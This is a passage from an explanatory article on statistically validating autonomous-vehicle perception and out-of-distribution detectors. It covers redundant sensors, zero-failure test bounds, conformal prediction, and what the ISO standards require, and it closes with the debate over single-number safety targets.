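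Werling and colleagues are more optimistic about redundancy because their channels use different types of sensor. In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 test encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. The formula (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2) gives estimated failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss a pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

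A shared cause can remove much of this saving. Suppose each sensor misses 0.2% of pedestrians, and half of those misses happen in heavy spray, which affects 1% of encounters. Each sensor then misses 10% of pedestrians in spray, and at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in 0.028% of all encounters, about 24 times as often as if their failures were independent. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the data by such causes, which works only for causes engineers have identified. They also concede that the dependence between failures is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

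### Testing the detector on a collection of hazards

An OOD detector that can make the car brake is also a second channel, alongside the perception model. Developers can account for correlation between the two by testing the detector on the perception model's errors. This estimates P(no alarm | error), which already reflects any tendency of the two to fail together.

If the detector catches every case in a collection of N independent hazardous errors, the number needed to support a detection rate d with 95% confidence is

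N = ln(0.05) / ln(d).

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to software that checks customers' ages at shop tills. The formula requires 59 cases for a detection rate of 95% and 299 for 99%. As with hours of driving, each failure raises the number required. The figures for 90% below also appear in *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023), where each case is a component that must survive a strain test.

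| Cases missed | To support 90% | To support 95% | To support 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 75 | 153 | 773 |

The cases have to be independent, so 59 frames of the same deer count as one case.

As in the motorway calculation, if the perception model has at most one severe miss per 1,000 hours, an OOD detector that catches 95% of them in time is enough. To have 95% confidence in both figures at once, the developer can aim for 97.5% confidence in each. This takes about 3,700 hours without a severe miss and 72 hazardous cases without a detector failure, which looks far more manageable than 60,000 hours.

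The 72 cases are hard to collect. If the car has one severe miss per 1,000 hours, collecting 72 in ordinary driving takes 72,000 hours, longer than the direct test. The method saves time only if the cases come from another source, such as a test track, a simulator or an older and worse perception model. The developer then has to argue that the detector would do equally well on misses on the road.

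For a known hazard, that argument can be fairly strong. In an example by Werling and colleagues, engineers on a test track stage 1,000 cases of a vehicle intruding into the lane. They draw the speeds, angles and positions at random from distributions measured in customers' cars, so the staged cases resemble real ones in those respects.

No such distribution exists for hazards that nobody has met yet. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that dangerous situations may have a heavy-tailed distribution, with many different hazards that are each very rare. If a collection represents only 80% of the hazardous errors on the road, catching all 59 cases supports a detection rate of only 0.80 × 95% = 76%, because the detector might miss all of the remaining 20%. More cases of the same kinds would not raise this figure above 80%. New kinds of cases can also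 reveal problems that earlier tests missed, as when SMIRK's developers tested its autoencoder, which had appeared almost harmless, on a construction worker.

Developers also have to prevent the detector from passing the test by raising too many alarms. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold after the test, making it just strict enough to catch every under-age customer. This meant flagging 18% of adults in a simulation with 60 under-age customers and 29% in one with 600, because one of the 600 looked unusually old.

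They caution that choosing the threshold afterwards could make the result too optimistic. But the bound still holds for independent cases and a single score. If the threshold is set at the lowest score among 59 hazardous cases, the true miss rate exceeds 5% only if none of the 59 comes from the lowest-scoring 5% of hazards. The probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The result becomes too optimistic if the developer also uses these cases to retrain the detector or choose among several detectors.

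### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. It assumes that the calibration cases and each future case are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2021) uses conformal prediction to keep the miss rate below ε with only about 1/ε hazardous cases. If the threshold is the lowest score among 19 such cases, the detector misses the next hazard only if that hazard has the lowest score of all 20, which has a probability of 5%.

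This takes fewer than 59 cases because the guarantee is weaker. The 5% is an average over all the collections of cases the developer might have gathered. For 38% of those collections, the resulting threshold has a true miss rate above 5%. Luo and colleagues argue that an average is enough for individual drivers, who rarely face more than one collision. They accept that an average is less reassuring for the operator of a large fleet, because failures may be correlated.

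Calibrating on hazardous cases raises the same question of how well those cases represent conditions on the road. Many OOD detectors avoid this question by calibrating only on normal data, but then the guarantee covers only false alarms. The method sets the threshold so that a new normal input has at most, say, a 4% chance of exceeding it. Because the calculation uses no unfamiliar inputs, it cannot limit how many of them the detector misses. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy the same guarantee and miss 96% of unfamiliar inputs.

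*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) calibrated a detector in this way on normal pedestrian movements. In simulation, the detector raised false alarms on 4.4% of normal data, close to the intended 4%, and recognised 91.3% of the unfamiliar behaviour, in which the pedestrian runs straight at the car. In a second test, with a larger prediction model, it missed 19 of 230 unfamiliar tracks. Both detection rates were measured on one type of behaviour, and the guarantee does not cover them.

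Even the bound on false alarms holds only on average across calibration sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) calibrated a detector for a 10% false-alarm rate on 53 separate sets of 10,000 images, and the actual rate varied from set to set. They propose corrected versions of AUROC and FPR95 that allow for this variation. These are more conservative, but they don't show how the detector would score on a different kind of OOD image.

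Low false-alarm rates also require a lot of calibration data. A guarantee of one false alarm in 36,000 frames needs at least 35,999 calibration frames. Neighbouring frames from the same drive are too similar to be exchangeable with a new one, so Contreras and colleagues took only one data point from each recorded track.

### What the standards require

None of the three ISO documents for road vehicles gives a miss rate that an OOD detector must achieve. ISO 26262 has hourly targets for random hardware faults, such as a bit flipping in memory, but these don't cover a neural network that misses a pedestrian while its hardware is working. Werling and colleagues add that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to fix every error they identify, which is impossible for a perception system because it will always fail occasionally.

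ISO 21448 comes closer. It distinguishes between an acceptance criterion, which expresses how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target, a value that developers use to argue that the system meets the criterion. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, analyse an example in one of its annexes. The example divides the tolerable rate of harm by three probabilities to obtain a tolerable rate R of hazardous behaviour. They are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous scenario, that nobody can control the situation, and that the outcome is severe. The required test duration is then

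−ln(1 − confidence) / R,

which is the zero-failure bound. The motorway calculation has the same structure, with 10⁻⁵ collisions an hour as the acceptance criterion, 0.199 in place of the three probabilities, and 60,000 hours as the validation target.

Putze and colleagues find three faults in the example. Its probabilities leave out some of the conditions they depend on. It considers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. It also takes the three probabilities from field data, as if they did not depend on the system. For example, a car that can drive itself only when following another vehicle will more often be behind a truck shedding ice. Putze and colleagues propose adding up the risk from every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event, and validating each probability for the specific system. Their sum is an upper bound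 only if engineers have identified every combination, so it leaves out the unknown hazards that an OOD detector is supposed to catch.

The annex is guidance. The binding clauses that Putze and colleagues examine allow developers to evaluate all risks qualitatively, so a manufacturer could comply without stating any hourly rate.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving an AI system's safety requirements from sources such as the definition of its input space, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. But Werling and colleagues point out that the standard assumes someone has already translated the vehicle's risk limit into target metrics and error rates for the AI component. They say the other two standards do not explain how to do this for a car that drives without supervision.

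### The case against a single number

Koopman and Widen argue that even a well-supported accident rate would not show that a vehicle is safe. In their example, a system could halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths, which many people would find unacceptable. They also cite 74 incidents, reported by San Francisco's fire department, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Some robotaxis cause such problems by stopping when they cannot handle a situation, which is also a common response to an OOD alarm. A test that counts only collisions would score such a stop as a success.

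They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, including limits on who bears the risk and compliance with traffic law. Showing that a car meets these constraints takes hazard analysis, scenario tests and monitoring after release, as well as statistics. Scenario tests can reveal that a car stops in front of fire engines long before this happens often enough to measure its rate.

Defenders of quantification can accept most of this. Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis. Putze and colleagues point out that a manufacturer who states a numerical limit on harm must also estimate the remaining risk numerically. Koopman and Widen themselves include limits on total risk among their possible constraints, so the disagreement is mainly about whether such a limit is enough.

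Adding constraints also increases the amount of testing required. If missed pedestrians may account for only a tenth of the overall limit, showing this takes 600,000 hours of driving instead of 60,000. The same drives can count as evidence for several limits, but the strictest limit determines how many hours are needed.

After release, driving hours add up much faster. A thousand cars driving an hour a day accumulate 60,000 hours in two months, although they would need a way to detect misses that cause no collision. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires manufacturers to track safety indicators in the field, and BMW's framework allows the company to deactivate the system on particular stretches of road. Gottschalk and colleagues object to relying on field data instead of assessing risk before release, because the public would bear the risk while the manufacturer measures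 it.
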